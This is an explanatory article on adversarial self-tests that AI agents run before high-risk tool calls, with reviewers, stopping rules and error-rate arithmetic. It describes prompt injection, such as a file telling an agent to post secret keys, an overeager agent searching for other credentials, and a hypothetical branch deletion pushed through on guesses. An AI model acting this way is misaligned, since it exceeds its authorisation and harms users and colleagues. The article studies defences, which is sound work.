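# Adversarial self-testing of high-risk AI agent actions over several rounds: rationale and limits

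## What a self-test of an agent's action is and how it runs

An adversarial self-test is a check that an AI agent runs on its own proposed action before it acts. The agent states what it is about to do, such as delete files or send a payment. The same model then looks for the strongest objection to the action, answers it or gathers relevant facts, and gives a verdict. It can repeat this for several rounds, and the agent acts only if the proposal passes.

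An agent is a language model that acts through tools and not only through text. *How attackers persuade AI agents to break the rules*, from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), distinguishes agents from AI assistants by their autonomy: a person steers an assistant from message to message, whereas an agent receives a high-level goal and works out the steps. The model itself still produces only text, but part of that text is a tool call, which names a tool and the values to run it with, such as a shell command, the recipient and body of an email, or an account and an amount. A program around the model reads the tool call and executes it. The self-test takes place after the agent has written the call and before the program executes it.

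### High-risk operations

Most tool calls don't need a self-test. A high-risk operation is an action that is hard to undo, affects people or systems beyond the task, or exposes data or money. Judging how hard an action is to undo is itself difficult. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools into five classes. The tools came from 20 servers that connect language models to other software.

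| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside has changed | Act |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the agent's side can write it back unaided, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or draw on a pre-approved budget |
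| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unbounded effort; includes changes to access rights and credentials | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect, as with disclosed data | Never act alone |

In the draft labels, 62.1% of the tools are in R0 and 21.5% are in R4. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if the cost of compensation is prohibitive.

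An action may not be fully reversible even if it has an undo command. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on Git, the program most programmers use to keep the history of their code. After an ordinary commit (a saved change), the documented undo restored everything they measured. When a merge was half finished, the same undo lost the record of the merge. When a colleague had added a later commit, it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. Restoring a saved copy of a text file also erased other people's later edits in every trial that included any.

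A faulty draft can be rewritten, but a faulty tool call can't always be undone. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes this hazard as asymmetric, because one irreversible mistake can wipe out hours of correct work and no later reasoning can repair it. *Parallax* (2026) makes it a design principle to save the system's state before each destructive action, which helps with files and databases. It also acknowledges that rollback may not undo sent emails, published messages and calls to other companies' systems, so for these the checks before execution matter more.

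The technique comes from work on text, where the asymmetry hardly mattered. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had a model answer a prompt designed to draw out harmful advice, criticise its answer against a written principle, and rewrite it. They ran this cycle four times per prompt, each time with a principle drawn at random from sixteen, and trained a model on the revisions. They judged that the first revision removed most of the harm and that the gains from later ones were harder to see. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) moved the cycle from training into everyday use, with one model drafting, writing feedback on the draft and refining it, for at most four iterations. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to agents. After a failed attempt, their agent writes down what went wrong, the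 environment is reset, and the agent tries again with the note in memory. This works in a simulated household, but a live customer database can't be reset in this way, so a self-test has to put the reflection before the attempt. It also needs the power to stop the action, which none of these three methods had.

### The procedure

A full self-test of an action has seven steps.

1. A rule outside the model marks a proposed tool call as high-risk and holds it back.
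2. The agent states the action by its real effect and cites the words in which the user authorised it.
3. The critic, which in a self-test is the same model, writes the strongest objection it can find.
4. The agent answers with an argument, or runs a read-only probe that could prove the objection right.
5. The critic gives a renewed verdict: allow the action, block it, or send back a narrower one, which starts again at step 2.
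6. Objection, reply and verdict make one round. The test stops at a block or after a fixed number of rounds, and the action runs only if every round allowed it.
7. A person decides after repeated blocks, or when the verdict hangs on something that only the user knows.

The loop in the middle follows Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*. Their agent proposes an action, and a verifier built on the same base model rejects it if it finds a risk. The agent then proposes again until the verifier accepts or the iterations run out. The detailed critic and the hand-over to a person come from Roy and Singh (2026), *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes how the company's coding agent screens its actions, has the most detailed rules for triggers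 and authorisation. None of the three systems runs the whole sequence.

Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the current project without a check, because version history makes such edits easy to review. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a reviewer. Kang and colleagues' system instead scores each proposed call. It looks for a sequence π of calls that would undo the proposed call and gives each undo step u a value φ(u) between 0 and 1. The score is the lowest of these values, φ(π) = min φ(u), so a single step with no remedy makes it zero. The system vetoes any call that scores below 0.80.

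A trigger based only on the tool will miss actions that are dangerous only because of what came before. Fetching a web page is harmless until the agent has read private data, which it could then put in the web address. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs against a rule that treats every channel to the outside as irreversible once the session has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. The rule would have paused the attacker's action in all 29 attacks that they could tie to a particular call. A simpler rule that pauses writes and allows reads caught 18, and the stricter rule caught the other 11 because it counts a web request as a way to send data out. The stricter rule added only nine pauses in the harmless runs, but the total there was already high, at 1,904 pauses in 1,209 runs. If each pause set off a three-round test, an average harmless run would contain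 nearly five rounds of testing. The replay tested only the trigger, since no critic reviewed the paused actions.

Much of the later argument depends on how the action is stated. Anthropic tells its reviewer to judge a command by what it does rather than how it reads. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer judges the script, and a chain of joined commands counts as one action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Tang and colleagues add a step that rewrites the concrete record as a general description, such as "an agent deleting files without verifying their importance", because models recognise risks more reliably in that form.

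Roy and Singh's prompt illustrates what the "strongest" objection can mean in practice. Their agent drafts recommendations on insurance applications. The critic acts as a sceptical internal reviewer who checks every stated fact against the application, lists unsupported assumptions and breaches of guidelines with a severity for each, and invents at least one stress scenario. It may not approve unless it can verify all material claims. If it finds nothing wrong, it has to say so and justify that conclusion. A vague request to reconsider works less well, at least for text. Madaan and colleagues got weaker revisions from generic feedback than from feedback that named a concrete fault.

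The verdict can be more than a yes or no. *AURA-Eval* (2026) separates situations where some available action fulfils the request and avoids the risk from those where none does. Where none does, the agent can refuse, warn, ask what the user meant, request authorisation or propose something else. Where a safe action does exist, refusing merely because risk is present is an error. So a check has two error rates. The miss rate (false-negative rate) is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and the false-alarm rate (false-positive rate) is the share of harmless actions it blocks. A check that blocks every action has a miss rate of zero but makes the agent useless.

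The stopping rule determines what happens when the rounds run out and how many approvals a proposal needs. Madaan and colleagues return the latest draft when the iterations run out. This is sensible for an essay but dangerous for a deletion, so a high-risk operation must not go ahead if the rounds run out before it is approved. Tang and colleagues stop at the first acceptance, so each further round gives the agent another chance to get something past the verifier. If approval is required in every round, each further round instead gives the critic another chance to stop a bad action. Roy and Singh allow one cycle of critique and revision, then pass the recommendation to a human underwriter, who makes every binding decision. Claude Code turns to the user later, after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and ends the process if no user is present. Anthropic's reason for not asking about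 every action is that people who face a long run of approval prompts stop reading them closely.

### Arguing and probing

The model can reply to an objection by arguing or by probing. When it argues, it writes more text from what it already has: the conversation, the files it has read, and what it learned in training. When it probes, it gathers new information about the world. For example, it might do a dry run that lists what a command would delete, count the database rows that match a condition, or look up who owns a server. Arguing adds no such information, though it can draw out something the model had overlooked.

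*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), makes the same distinction for self-correction in general. It separates feedback that a model generates itself from feedback that uses outside information, such as a code interpreter or a search engine, and finds stronger evidence for self-correction with reliable outside feedback. The same reasoning applies to actions. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that a database is a test copy. If asked whether deleting it could hurt anyone, the agent will answer, based on that belief, that nobody depends on test copies. More rounds of argument will refine this answer, but a query for the database's current connections could quickly refute it.

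A probe must have no side effects, which is hard to guarantee. Waghmare and Sufi point out that a database command beginning with SELECT, which normally only reads data, can call functions that write it. In their own review, an AI assistant recommended classifying a browser search tool as harmless and missed an option that saves the results to a file.

The other hazard is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads to divert it from the user's task. Anything a probe returns could contain such instructions. Anthropic withholds tool output from its reviewer for this reason, even though the reviewer then often cannot tell whether the agent looked up a target or made it up. A probe that returns a date, a count or an owner's name from a trusted system gives an attacker less opportunity to insert instructions than one that returns free text.

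### Who the critic is

Critics differ mainly in how much they share with the agent. In a same-conversation check, the model judges the action in the conversation where it proposed it, so it can see the user's words, the files, its own reasoning and any injected instructions. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tests two versions of this check. The model judges its action either within the same response or a turn later, when it gets the action back labelled as its own earlier output. For comparison, the model also scores the action as an unlabelled proposal, on the same scale from 0 to 10. These tests are on-policy when the model judges actions it has just produced, and off-policy when the actions come from elsewhere. The distinction matters because a critic may do well on other systems' mistakes and badly on its own.

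In a fresh-context check, a new copy of the same model reviews the action as outside material, without the earlier conversation. The copy does not inherit the agent's chain of reasoning or its investment in the plan, but it has the same training and therefore the same gaps in its knowledge. Copies of one model can easily make shared errors, which are mistakes that several rounds or several reviewers make on the same action.

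A separate reviewer is a model call with its own instructions, used only to allow or block an action. It may run on a different model from the agent or on the same one, as Tang and colleagues' verifier does. The reviewer's input can matter as much as its model. Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to allow an action. Roy and Singh's critic, which they call self-critique, falls somewhere between a fresh-context check and a separate reviewer because it is the same model under a different prompt and receives both the agent's draft and the reasoning behind it.

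Independent red-teaming differs most from a self-test. People or models outside the team and the agent under test try to make the system fail, typically over days and with their own ideas of what to attack. They can find out which kinds of deletion the self-test fails to block, but they are not there to stop a particular deletion when the agent attempts it.

### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic names four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. They are useful for judging a self-test because its chance of success is different for each.

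Overeager behaviour serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic's examples include an agent that got a login error and began searching the system for other credentials. Nothing in the reasoning looks hostile, so a critic may struggle to argue that the action is harmful. The critic can succeed by arguing that the user didn't permit it, because the user's own words are already in the conversation as evidence. A self-test could in principle catch such an action by argument alone, provided that the critic reads those words narrowly.

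When an agent makes an honest mistake, it misjudges how far the effects of its action reach. It mistakes a shared resource for a private one, or somebody else's branch for its own. The critic is likely to share the agent's false belief, and only a probe can correct it.

In a prompt injection attack, a critic working in the same conversation as the agent has also read the planted instructions, which may steer its critique as well as the agent's action. A critic that never received those instructions is better placed to judge the action. In Anthropic's example, a file tells the agent to post secret keys to an outside address. A reviewer that sees only the user's request and the attempted post has enough information to block it.

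The remaining cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in its account that it had not seen this in practice, though it tests each new model for it. A self-test is inherently weak against such a model, because the critic would share the agent's goal and could raise objections that are easy to answer.

### An example over three rounds

In one entry in Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a named line of work in Git. Programmers keep local branches on their own machines and share remote branches with colleagues through a server. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The request and the command come from the log, but the self-test that follows is a fictitious illustration.

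Suppose the pattern matches fourteen branches and the agent tests its plan by argument alone. In round one, the critic objects that the user never mentioned the shared server. The agent replies that the user's machine holds only two local branches, too few to need cleaning up, so the request must have meant the remote ones, and the verdict is to go ahead. In round two, the critic objects that colleagues may still need the branches, and the agent points out that their names contain last year's dates. In round three, the critic objects that work could be lost, and the agent replies that anyone with a copy can restore a branch. This is the kind of undo claim that failed in the Git tests, because nobody has checked that such copies exist. The plan passes all three rounds, although the agent has learned nothing new about the branches and its last two replies rest on a guess that they are no longer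 in use.

Suppose the agent answers the objection in round two with a lookup. It queries the author and date of the last commit on each branch, which changes nothing on the server. The user made the last commit on eleven branches, more than a year ago, and a colleague committed work to the other three this week. The critic blocks the deletion of all fourteen, so the agent proposes deleting only the eleven. In round three, the strongest objection to that plan is the one from round one, that the user may have meant local branches only. No query to the server can answer it, so the agent shows the user the eleven names, says that they are on the shared server, and waits for a reply.

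Anthropic's rules would have blocked the original command because the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. A critic that read the request that strictly could have stopped the agent in round one without any lookup. The lookup caught a separate fault, the agent's mistaken belief about whose branches these were. If it had shown fourteen abandoned branches, all belonging to the user, the agent would have had a better case for deleting them but still wouldn't have had permission. The date of the last commit is also only a rough sign of use, because a release script may depend on a branch that nobody has changed for a year, and this query would not reveal that.

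## What further rounds can add in theory

In a self-test, the model that chose an action also has to find any fault in it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) argue in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one. This is their response to the objection that a model which understands its flaws could perhaps have avoided them. They compare the situation to computational complexity theory, which studies problems whose solutions are quick to check but, as far as anyone knows, slow to find.

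The same argument applies to agents. An agent working towards the user's goal has to pick one tool call from a vast number of possible ones, while the critic only has to answer one question about one call. If judging is easier than choosing, a model can reject an action that it would itself have taken. This is the main rationale for a self-test, but it supports only the critique itself, and repeating the critique needs a separate argument.

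### The generator-validator gap

A model's judgements of its own answers often disagree with those answers, which researchers call the generator-validator gap. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from September 2023 in which ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8?" with 15 but then called "7+8=15" false. The researchers measured how often a model's judgement matched its own output. A model that approves everything would get a perfect score on a naive version of this test, so they also asked for wrong answers, or had the model choose between two texts in random order. GPT-4, as of mid-2023, was consistent 75.8% of the time on average. Its score was 95.3% on knowledge questions but 52%, against 50% for guessing, when it had to tell which of two conflicting instructions a text followed.

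In the arithmetic example, the validator got the sum wrong. So the gap is useful to a self-test only if the model's verdicts are better than its choices. This seems to be true of the agents that Tang and colleagues studied, which often take actions that they can identify as risky.

Saunders and colleagues divide judging into discrimination, which is telling whether an answer has a flaw, and critique, which is putting the flaw into words. At OpenAI, they trained each model to write summaries, discriminate and critique, so that the critic would have the same knowledge as the writer. To compare the three abilities on one scale, they had the model write two answers and kept the one that its discriminator rated higher, or the one with the less severe valid critique. The gap is how much better the kept answer is than a single answer.

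Both discrimination and critique beat plain generation, except where a model could not do the task at all. Discrimination did better on summaries and a logic puzzle, while critique did better on addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, discrimination kept its lead as the models grew. A model may therefore detect that something is wrong without being able to name the fault. In a self-test, the critic should be allowed to block an action even after the agent has answered its stated objection, because its verdict may reflect more than that objection.

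These results probably overstate how well a self-test would work. People or an exact program decided which critiques were valid, but nobody checks the critic in an agent's self-test. Choosing the better of two answers is also a different task from deciding whether a single action is safe enough to run.

Judging an answer isn't always easier than producing one, which Saunders and colleagues list among the limits of their approach. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found no positive gap in small models under nearly all the verification methods it tried, although the models could generate some correct answers. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites research in which models generate better than they verify. For tool calls, the difficulty depends largely on the question. Checking whether the user permitted a deletion means reading a few sentences, but tracing its effects on colleagues' work can be much harder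 than writing the delete command.

### When any round can block

If judging is easier than choosing, a single verdict already helps. A second helps only if the first was partly due to chance, or if a new objection reveals a fault that the first verdict missed. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) explains that averaging K evaluations by the same model reduces their random variation in proportion to 1/K but leaves any systematic bias unchanged. In its tests, accuracy rose from 74.7% with one evaluation to 77.5% with sixteen.

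Repetition can improve a self-test more than it improves an average, because one block is enough to stop the action. Let r be the share of dangerous actions that a single round blocks and f the share of harmless actions it blocks, and suppose the rounds make errors independently. A dangerous action then gets through only if all k rounds pass it, so the miss rate is (1 − r)ᵏ. A harmless action must also pass every round, so the false-alarm rate is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

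The rates in this and the following calculations are illustrative, not measured. With r = 0.6, f = 0.05 and k = 3, the miss rate falls from 40% to 6.4%, and the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 14.3%. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous.

| Rounds | Dangerous actions caught, of 10 | False alarms, of 9,990 | False alarms per additional catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 500 | 83 |
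| 2 | 8.4 | 974 | 198 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 1,425 | 470 |

Each round leaves fewer dangerous actions to catch, while the number of harmless ones stays nearly constant, so each additional catch brings more false alarms than the last. After three rounds, only about one block in 153 stops a dangerous action. The third round is worthwhile only if one dangerous action would do more harm than 470 false alarms. That could well be true of wiping a customer database, but hardly of sending a calendar invitation to the wrong person.

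The number of false alarms depends heavily on the trigger. If it sends only 200 actions to the self-test, including all ten dangerous ones, three rounds produce 27 false alarms and catch just as many dangerous actions. Reducing false alarms by improving the critic is harder. Each of the three rounds could block at most 1.7% of harmless actions if together they are to produce no more false alarms than a single round that blocks 5%.

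Requiring more than one round to block an action would also reduce false alarms. If two of the three rounds must block it, the false-alarm rate drops to 0.7%, but the miss rate rises to 35.2%. If all three must block it, the miss rate is 78.4%. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tested similar rules on models that check their own answers, flagging an answer if any, most or all of several checks found it wrong. Rules that raised fewer false alarms also caught fewer errors, and self-correction still changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right.

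A critic that sends back a narrower action does more than allow or block, and this calls for a different calculation. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, compares results before and after a model revises them. Let p₀ be the share of results that are sound at the start, c the share of faulty ones that the revision corrects, and γ the share of sound ones that it spoils. The share of sound results then changes by

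(1 − p₀)c − p₀γ.

Revision breaks even when c is p₀/(1 − p₀) times γ. This factor is 3 when 75% of results start out sound, 19 when 95% do, and 999 in the example with ten dangerous actions in 10,000. In that example, even a revision that repaired every dangerous action would leave more faulty actions than before if it spoiled just over 0.1% of the harmless ones. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes the same point about models that start with high accuracy.

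That count treats all faults as equal, though a narrower command that leaves some old files in place does less damage than one that deletes the wrong files. Reitich also excludes checks that only give a verdict from this accounting, because they change no output. The right measures for those checks are the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

### Errors that the rounds share

The fall to a 6.4% miss rate depends on independent errors, which copies of one model are unlikely to make. Suppose that no round can catch 30% of the dangerous actions, while a single round still catches 60% of all of them. It must then catch 0.6/0.7, or 85.7%, of those that can be caught. Three rounds miss

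0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.857)³ = 30.2%.

Two rounds bring the miss rate down to 31.4%, and no number of further rounds can bring it below 30%, so a third adds almost nothing. A single round gives the same results as in the independent case, so a developer who measures only one round can't tell whether more rounds will help.

*SAGE* (2026) gives a general form of this limit for systems with several layers of safeguards. However small each layer's own miss rate is, the guaranteed joint miss rate can't fall below the probability of a failure common to all the layers. The paper calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact". The problem predates language models, and *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) traces it to Knight and Leveson, who showed that the independence assumption failed in multi-version programming, where separate teams write versions of the same program in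 the hope that their faults will differ.

Real actions probably vary by degree in how hard they are to catch. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives each candidate answer its own probability q of passing a check. The model ranges from independent checks to checks that always repeat the first verdict. If any round of a self-test can block an action, the miss rate after k rounds is the average of qᵏ over all dangerous actions. The independent formula raises the average q to the power k, so it overstates the benefit of repetition whenever actions differ in difficulty. For example, if q follows a beta distribution with parameters 0.4 and 0.6, its average is 40% and three rounds miss 22.4% of dangerous actions. Differences in difficulty can be large. In the data that Iyengar analysed, a third of 11,015 wrong mathematics answers passed at least six of eight model judges.

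A separate reviewer may catch dangerous actions that the self-test can't. If it catches 60% of those that get past the three rounds, the miss rate falls from 30.2% to 12.1%. A single round followed by this reviewer would miss 16%, still far fewer than three rounds alone. If the reviewer has the same 5% false-alarm rate and its false alarms are independent, one round plus the reviewer blocks 9.8% of harmless actions, compared with 14.3% for three rounds alone.

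The reviewer's 60% catch rate is the doubtful part of this calculation. The dangerous actions that reach the reviewer are the ones that were hardest for the self-test to catch, and they may be hard for the reviewer too. If half of the actions that the self-test can never catch are also impossible for the reviewer to catch, and the reviewer catches 60% of everything else that gets through, the combined miss rate is 21.1%. A reviewer's average performance on all dangerous actions is therefore a poor guide to its value here. A developer would have to measure its performance on dangerous actions that have already passed the self-test.

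### When verdicts can be reversed

So far, we have assumed that a block is final. If the last verdict decides instead, the agent can argue its way out of an earlier block. Suppose a dangerous action starts out approved, because the agent has proposed it. In each round, the action has a 0.3 probability of being blocked if it is currently approved, and a 0.2 probability of regaining approval if it is currently blocked.

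| Round | Chance of a block if the last verdict counts | Chance of a block if any block is final |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 45% | 51% |
| 3 | 52.5% | 65.7% |
| Limit | 60% | 100% |

In the long run, new blocks and withdrawn ones balance. The limit is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 60%, and more rounds won't raise it.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same kind of curve for models that revise answers to questions. Their model has two rates: the confidence level CL, which is the probability that a correct answer stays correct in the next round, and the critique score CS, which is the probability that a wrong answer becomes correct. After t rounds, the accuracy is

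Accₜ = Upp − αᵗ(Upp − Acc₀),

where Acc₀ is the initial accuracy, Upp = CS/(1 − CL + CS) is the limit, and α = CL − CS sets how fast the accuracy approaches it. If "correct" means that the verdict on a dangerous action is a block, the table's middle column follows from CL = 0.8, CS = 0.3 and Acc₀ = 0. The limit does not depend on the initial accuracy. When CL = 1, correct answers are never lost and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − CS)ᵗ(1 − Acc₀), which matches the rule that any block is final.

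Yang and colleagues tested the theory by having eight models answer questions from eight datasets and then asking each question again for five rounds. The curves they predicted from one round of correction closely matched the measured curves. The theory assumes that the model receives only its latest answer and that both rates stay constant. A same-conversation check violates the first assumption because the model can see every earlier objection and reply. If a long record of successful replies made the critic less likely to object, the chance of a new block would fall from round to round, and the true limit would be lower than the formula predicts.

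*MarkovScale* (2026) and *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) use the same two-state model, which tracks only whether an answer is correct and ignores the quality of the reasoning. *MarkovScale* calls this a deliberate simplification. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* concludes that most answers will eventually be correct if each round is more likely to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a correct one. Even without that condition, it adds, a majority vote over several separate runs can succeed, because correct answers agree with each other while wrong ones differ. A self-test can't rely on this effect because it has only two verdicts, so all the runs that wrongly allow an action also agree with each other.

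Making blocks final raises the catch rate, but it also makes every false alarm permanent. Suppose each round blocks a harmless action with probability 0.05 if it isn't already blocked, and the critic withdraws a mistaken block with probability 0.5 in each later round. After three rounds, the action is blocked in 8.3% of cases if the last verdict counts, compared with 14.3% if any block is final. One compromise would be to let the critic withdraw a block only when a probe has produced new evidence, so that the agent can't reverse the block by rewording its case.

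Making approval final is the dangerous choice. *The 4/δ Bound* (2025) studies a loop in which a model keeps submitting work to a verifier. It treats the loop as an absorbing Markov chain, a random process with a state it never leaves once reached. Here that state is "verified", and the process is certain to reach it eventually. This is reassuring if the verifier accepts only correct work. But if a critic has a 40% chance of passing a dangerous action each time, an agent that keeps submitting it unchanged has a 78.4% chance of getting it approved within three attempts.

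### Debate without new evidence

Several copies of a model can also debate a question. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that this helps. In their model, each copy assigns weights to the possible answers and draws its own answer at random according to those weights. It then sees the other copies' answers and increases the weight of each answer according to how many copies gave it. If the copies it listens to have, on average, the same belief in the correct answer as it does, its expected belief stays the same from one round to the next, a property that makes the process a martingale. Individual debates can still move towards or away from the correct answer, but these movements cancel out on average.

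The theoretical model includes only counts of answers, not the quality of the arguments for them, and no new evidence enters the debate. Choi and colleagues also tested real models, which could read each other's responses, on seven benchmarks. With five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the best form of debate averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 72% for a single copy and 77% for a majority vote without debate. The copies only answered questions, and none was assigned to object or had the power to stop anything.

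The balance disappears if the process favours correct answers. When Choi and colleagues fixed each copy's answer as soon as it was right, accuracy on formal logic questions after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. This required the answer key, which no agent has. Making every block final doesn't have the same effect, because it preserves mistaken blocks along with correct ones. A probe can favour correct answers without an answer key because it brings in new evidence.

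### The human precedent

Psychologists had studied a similar technique in people long before. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed that several biases in social judgement come from a failure to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. They tested whether getting people to consider the opposite would reduce bias in two tasks, taking in new evidence about social issues and testing impressions of someone's personality. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer later found that a starting figure had less influence on experts' judgement when the experts listed arguments against it. Both studies concern the critique, not the number of rounds or the power to block. The critic's sincerity may matter as well. Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that sincere dissenters did more to improve a group's thinking than assigned devil's advocates. The critic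 in a self-test is closer to an assigned devil's advocate, since its prompt tells it to object.

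## Experiments on models correcting their own answers

In most controlled experiments on repeated self-critique, a model answers a question, reviews its answer and answers again. The researchers then compare both answers with an answer key. These experiments test the critique and sometimes the repetition, but not the power to block an action, because the model only replaces one answer with another.

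These experiments are relevant to agent actions because they show how well a model recognises its own errors without new information, and how readily it abandons a correct answer. The critic in a self-test makes the same kind of judgement about a tool call. But the percentages from the experiments don't apply to actions. A model has to correct a wrong answer, whereas a self-test can block a dangerous action without correcting it. Models also get many of the test questions wrong, while most actions an agent proposes are harmless. And a maths problem contains everything needed to solve it, but the facts that make a deletion dangerous may be on a server the agent hasn't looked at.

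A self-test can fail in two ways that resemble a model abandoning a right answer. The agent may give up a sound action under criticism, or the critic may withdraw a sound objection after the agent replies.

### Gains that depended on the answer key

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that early reports of large gains from self-correction relied on access to the right answers. In some of that work, including part of Reflexion, the program compared each answer with the key and ended the loop once the answer was right. The model therefore got another try at every wrong answer but never had a chance to change a right one.

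Huang and colleagues first repeated this set-up on grade-school arithmetic and on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. With the answer key, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the multiple-choice questions. Each question has five options and the loop allowed two retries, so retrying at random among the untried options would have raised the score to 87.9%. The gain is therefore weak evidence that critique helped. GPT-4 reached 85.5% with critique, but random retries would have given it 91.0%.

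They then removed the answer key and let the models decide whether to change their answers. In each round, the model reviewed its answer in writing and answered again without new information.

| Model | Task | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Arithmetic | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
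| GPT-4 | Arithmetic | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | Everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Arithmetic | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Everyday knowledge | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% | not tested |
| Llama-2 | Arithmetic | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | not tested |
| Llama-2 | Everyday knowledge | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% | not tested |

Every model was less accurate at the end than on its first answers. On a third task, 100 questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4 stayed at 49% after one round and fell to 43% after the second. For the first two tasks, the researchers tested every model except GPT-3.5 on samples of 200 questions, so some of the small drops amount to only a few answers. When GPT-3.5 changed an arithmetic answer, it more often turned a right one wrong than a wrong one right. On the everyday questions, the wrong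 options often look somewhat relevant, and a request to find problems may have pushed the model towards one of them.

A second check compared debate with majority voting on arithmetic problems, using nine GPT-3.5 responses per problem for each method. Three copies of the model debating for two rounds reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote over nine separate responses reached 88.2%. By the same standard, a fair comparison for a three-round self-test is a set of separate verdicts that uses the same number of model calls, rather than a single verdict.

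Some gains from self-correction arose because the first prompt left out instructions that the feedback prompt contained. This happened in a constrained writing task from the Self-Refine work. When the first prompt included those instructions, the first draft scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%. This suggests that a rule written only into the critic's prompt may be more useful in the agent's own prompt.

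### When self-correction works

Kamoi and colleagues surveyed work up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct their own answers in general tasks. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those whose answers split into parts the model can check one at a time. Reliable outside feedback helped, as did fine-tuning (further training) on large amounts of data.

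They also say that a fair test requires the first answer to be the best the model can give with the information available to the reviewer. If only the reviewer may search the web, an improvement may come from the search rather than the review. The lookup in the branch example raises the same question, because the agent could have checked the last commits before it proposed any deletion, and the self-test gives it an occasion to do so.

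*Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) was the main dissent of that period. It attributed the earlier failures to leading prompts and to temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each word is, which Liu and colleagues set to zero. In their example of a leading prompt, a model answered "field" when asked where to find a snake in tall grass. It switched to "tropical forest" when asked to find problems with the answer and improve it, but kept "field" when given a neutral request to verify the answer.

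Their gains are small, however. On the 1,221 everyday-knowledge questions, GPT-3.5 went from 75.92% to 76.00% when it gave its verdict before its reasons, a gain of one question. When it gave its reasons first, it reached 76.49%, a gain of seven. Huang and colleagues had also run GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at zero temperature and told them that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect", and accuracy still fell. The dissenting results show that careful prompts can prevent most of the damage in one model, but they are weak evidence that a round without new information is worth running.

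An adversarial self-test deliberately uses a leading prompt when it asks the model for the strongest objection. This prompt needn't decide the verdict, because the agent's program can then ask for the verdict in neutral words and have the model give its reasons before its decision.

### The same error under another name

A model may leave an error in place because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it doesn't apply the knowledge it has. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these causes by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. Only the error's location differed, so both versions gave the model the same information. The simplest planted errors were wrong answers to trivial questions, and the most complex were faulty steps in long calculations.

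Tsui compares how often a model reaches the right answer after an error presented as its own with how often it does so after a user's error. The blind spot is defined as one minus the ratio of the first rate to the second. For example, a model that recovers from 21% of errors presented as its own and 60% of the user's errors has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

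This figure overstates the problem for a self-test, because in the own-error version the model continues its response without being asked to check it. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%. But the test contains only wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how many right answers the same word would lead the model to change.

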